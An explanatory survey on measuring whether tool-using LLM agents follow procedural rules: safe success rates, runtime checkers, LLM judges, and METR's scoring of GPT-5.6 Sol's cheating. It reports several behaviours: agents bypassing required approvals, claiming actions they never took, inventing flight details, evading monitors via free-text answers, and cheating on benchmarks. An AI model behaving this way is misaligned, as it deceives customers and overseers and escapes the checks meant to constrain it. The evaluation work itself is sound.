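These rules don't cover most of what the agent tells customers. Just after the monitor has refused a payment, the agent could write "your refund is on its way" without breaking any rule about tool calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* puts rules about the meaning of free text in a separate class, which monitors that check only the structure of a trace cannot enforce. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed on AgentDojo, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through what it wrote in its answer.

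## Measuring whether agents complied

A monitor that refuses every tool call ensures perfect compliance with instruction A, because an agent that can't act can't pay without approval. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions before they run, calls such a checker "trivially safe but useless". Success rates, however, count a run as fully successful even if the agent pays first and gets approval afterwards. An evaluator therefore has to score both completion and compliance on the same run.

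### The safe success rate

The *safe success rate* is the share of all tasks in which the agent reached the right result and broke no rule on the way. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, write it as

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

where n is the number of tasks, Rᵢ is 1 if task i ended correctly and 0 otherwise, and Vᵢ is 1 if the agent broke at least one rule during it and 0 otherwise. The *unsafe success rate* is the ordinary success rate minus this figure.

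Suppose the shop tries its refund agent on 100 tasks. The agent completes 70, complies in 80, and does both in 55:

| | Complied | Broke a rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Not completed | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The safe success rate is 55% and the unsafe success rate is 15%. The totals alone don't determine these rates, because the 70 completed and 80 compliant tasks could overlap in anywhere from 50 to 70 cases. Multiplying the completion and compliance rates gives 56%, which happens to be close here, but this method assumes that completion and compliance are unrelated, which is false if the agent finishes more tasks by skipping approvals.

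The score also depends on the denominator. Counting only the tasks the agent completed gives a compliance rate of 79% rather than 55%, but an agent that completed a single task compliantly would score 100% on this measure.

"Completed" also has to cover correct refusals. In one of Sah and colleagues' tasks, a customer wants a full refund for a flight she says she booked ten hours ago. The record shows an older booking that the rules don't allow the agent to refund. The agent explains this and passes her to a human colleague, and the test counts that as a success. If a test contains many requests that should be refused, an agent that refuses everything will score well. Reporting results for permitted and forbidden requests separately is therefore safer, as the SOPBench results for ContrAgent did.

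### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues used the measure to find out what happens after a checker blocks an action. They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 shop and airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model worked in three arrangements. In the first, it called tools directly. In the second, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action before it ran. In the third, the checker's prompt also contained the domain's rules. They ran each task three times with each model in each arrangement, for a total of 2,970 runs. After a rejection, the agent received the reason and could try again, up to three times per turn.

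For GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, the checker blocked 94.1% of the forbidden actions that the agent proposed. Even so, very few tasks ended both safely and correctly:

| | Success, no checker | Safe success, no checker | Success, checker with rules | Safe success, checker with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
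| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The safe success rate stayed below 5% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, domain and arrangement, and reached 5.3% in the other. Sah and colleagues say the rates were low because the agents often bypassed required checks and, after a rejection, rarely found a permitted way to finish.

Safe success was close to zero without a checker as well, so the 94% and the 5% don't show that blocking ruined the tasks. With a checker, agents completed 18.7% of tasks when they met a rejection but no tool error, compared with 21.3% when they met neither. The clearest drawback was the extra computing. Runs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax, while Dantas and colleagues use the name for the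 gap between blocked actions and safe completion.

The 94% is also hard to reconcile with the audit of the finished runs, in which 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs contained the most common kind of violation. The system let an action through after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 runs. More likely, the checker and the audit applied different tests, so an action the checker approved could still count as a violation.

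The models are small, and a language model with 7 billion parameters played the customer, so the figures may not hold for stronger agents. In the tests of Agent-C and ContrAgent, which used more capable models and checks written as code, the agents completed about as many tasks with enforcement as without it. Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the verifier-tax figures, but found a similar gap in other settings. On one benchmark of web, mobile and robot agents, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks while respecting every safety constraint. On another, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably.

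### Right result, wrong procedure

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term *corrupt success* for a run that ends in the correct state after a procedural violation. They gave τ-bench tasks to three larger models, four times each, and counted a success only if the run also passed six checks. The agent's actions had to follow the policy, and its statements about the policy had to be correct. Its claims about what it had done had to match its tool calls, and the data it reported had to match the records. It also had to respect the customer's wishes and answer her questions.

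| | Shop: success | Shop: success and all six checks | Airline: success | Airline: success and all six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on model and domain. The checks also changed the ranking. Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on the shop tasks when only outcomes are scored, but loses to it when procedure is scored too. The checks lowered consistency scores the most. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop tasks in all four attempts, but completed only 24% of the shop tasks in all four attempts without any violations. Neither of the other models scored above 6% on this last measure in either domain.

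GPT-5 repeatedly promised to take an action that the customer had just confirmed, then didn't take it. Mistral-Large-3 made up flight details and miscalculated refunds. Some successes were accidental, because the simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry the action out.

This study and the one by Sah and colleagues both judge agents on τ-bench by outcome and procedure together, but they count different violations, so their rates aren't comparable. Cao and colleagues consider an unanswered question as disqualifying as a forbidden transaction, and suggest weighting violations by risk in future.

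A single minor rule can dominate such a score. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect outcome scores on τ²-bench, and found a procedural violation in 48 (83%). The most frequent violation across all the model's runs was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the customer would hardly notice. Xiao and colleagues found that without this rule, the share of tasks that the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed four times out of four with no violation rose from 0% in all three domains to 59%, 26% and 19%.

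An evaluator therefore has to publish the list of rules along with the rate. The shop could also sort its rules beforehand into those that disqualify a run, like A, and those whose violations it only wants reported. By contrast, AgentPex, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, marks an agent down for departing from a plan that a language model predicted, even though nobody told the agent to follow it.

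### Checking by program and by language model

A program can check the log to see whether an approval came before a payment, and it gives the same answer every time. It can check whether the agent explained the returns policy correctly only if somebody has reduced that question to a pattern in the text. A language model acting as a judge can compare the explanation with the policy, but it can misread either.

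For τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues checked 37 policy rules that a program can decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They left out rules that depend on facts in the shop's database. For the benchmark's airline domain alone, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about what the agent writes and 36 about the order of its steps. One of these rules forbids subjective comments, so a reader has to judge whether the agent followed it.

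Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on benchmarks including R-Judge, where its F1 score was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge and about 89% for people. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe records found. AgentAuditor, a newer judge that looks up similar past cases before deciding, did better than ContrAgent. The unsafe records that ContrAgent missed were ones where the meaning of the text mattered.

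#### Agreement with people

Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as their judge. They checked 150 randomly chosen assessments by hand and confirmed 134 (89.3%). They also checked all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2%, depending on the model. Sharma and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5 mini as their judge and found no false alarms among the 13 reported violations they checked, though this is a very small sample.

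These figures are much better than those for the judge of formal translations, where Rosa and colleagues agreed with the judge in only 13 of 24 cases. They mostly show that a reported violation is usually real, not how many violations the judges missed. GPT-5 was also one of the agents tested, and it scored well above the others. The violations the judge reported were about equally likely to be real for all three agents. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same pattern would appear if the judge missed the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

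The figures also depend on how common violations are. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the sessions with a violation and wrongly reports 5% of the others:

| Sessions with a violation, out of 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

A judge that looks excellent on a benchmark full of violations could therefore send a careful shop mostly false alarms.

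#### Agreement with itself

There is less evidence on whether a judge repeats its own verdict. Sharma and colleagues scored each run once, at a setting that lets the judge's output vary, and acknowledge that they didn't measure how the scores would change on a second pass. Xiao and colleagues ran their SOPBench tests three times. ContrAgent's results within a domain varied by at most 0.4 percentage points, while results from the setups that relied on a language model, including a judge, varied by 2 to 4 points. This is only indirect evidence, because the agent's behaviour also changed between trials. A shop can test the judge alone by giving it the same finished sessions several times and counting how many verdicts change.

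AgentPex first has a language model extract the rules from the agent's instructions, and this step can also introduce errors. Sharma and colleagues compared ten extracted rules with the original text. Nine were accurate, but one was missing the condition under which it applied. If the owner's instruction to ask her about refunds over $100 lost its condition, the judge would report every smaller refund that the agent paid without asking.

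A sensible approach, which Sharma and colleagues also propose, is to have a program check whatever can be determined from the log and use a judge for the rest. This also saves money, although judging isn't expensive. AgentPex took about two minutes and cost about two cents per run.

### Three scores for one model

Evaluators can agree on what an agent did and still score it differently because they disagree about what the instruction allowed. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, encountered this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

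METR gives a model more than a hundred programming tasks and estimates its *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes cheating as breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes.

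The estimate then depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours |

The first treatment resembles the safe success rate, and the last resembles an ordinary success rate. For the shop's 100 tasks, these rates are 55% and 70%, and leaving out every run with a violation gives 55 out of 80, or 69%. METR's values are much further apart, with the highest at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. R&D World reports a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle value. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

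Which value to use depends partly on what one wants to know. A company deciding whether to give the model a day's work should look at the first, since it doesn't want the work done by cheating. Someone worried about what the model could achieve if it ignored its instructions might learn more from the attempts METR normally marks as failures, but only if the shortcut solved the real problem, because a program that merely fools the test doesn't show that the model can do the task.

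OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post before publication, because METR had received sensitive information for the evaluation.

### Whether current models stay within their scope

Most of the public evidence on whether the newest models stay within their authorised scope comes from the companies that make them. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and claims in its safety overview that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within scope. The system card makes the same comparison and describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's additional safety work was meant to prevent both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model.

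An improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is reliable. Even a good average over 54,000 programming tasks would be weak evidence about an agent that pays refunds, because the shop's rules set different limits on what the agent may do. The shop should therefore run its own tests and repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model.

### How certain the findings are

Dantas and colleagues graded nine principal claims in their August 2026 survey with GRADE, a system from medicine for rating the strength of evidence. They started each claim at "High" and lowered it one level for each of four possible faults: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions far from real use, and too little data. Seven claims ended at "Very Low", the lowest of the four levels, which means the reported figure is likely to differ substantially from the true one.

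| Claim | Certainty |
|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a comprehensive safety benchmark | Moderate |
| Over 90% of translations into LTL are syntactically correct | Moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL are semantically correct | Very Low |
| Runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains | Very Low |
| Probabilistic monitoring warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | Very Low |
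| Enforcement reduces the safe success rate | Very Low |
| Checking a fixed workflow finds structural defects in under a second | Very Low |
| Self-criticism improves a model's plans by about 20% | Very Low |
| A proof method using the language Dafny succeeds 86% of the time | Very Low |

Each of the seven claims rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. Sah and colleagues' own figures further weaken the claim about enforcement, because they show no general fall in safe success when a checker was added. The uncertainty in the rating for 100% conformance is about whether the rules and the log match what happens in a real shop, since Agent-C's theorems guarantee conformance to its formal rules under stated assumptions.

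The ratings may be generous. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low", but Dantas and colleagues started at "High" because a benchmark has fixed tasks and automatic scoring. They advise readers who prefer the usual starting point to lower every rating by one level, which would leave no claim above "Low". The first claim in the table also comes from a 2024 benchmark of 16 agents, so even if its rating were firm, the shop would learn little from it about the models it can buy now.
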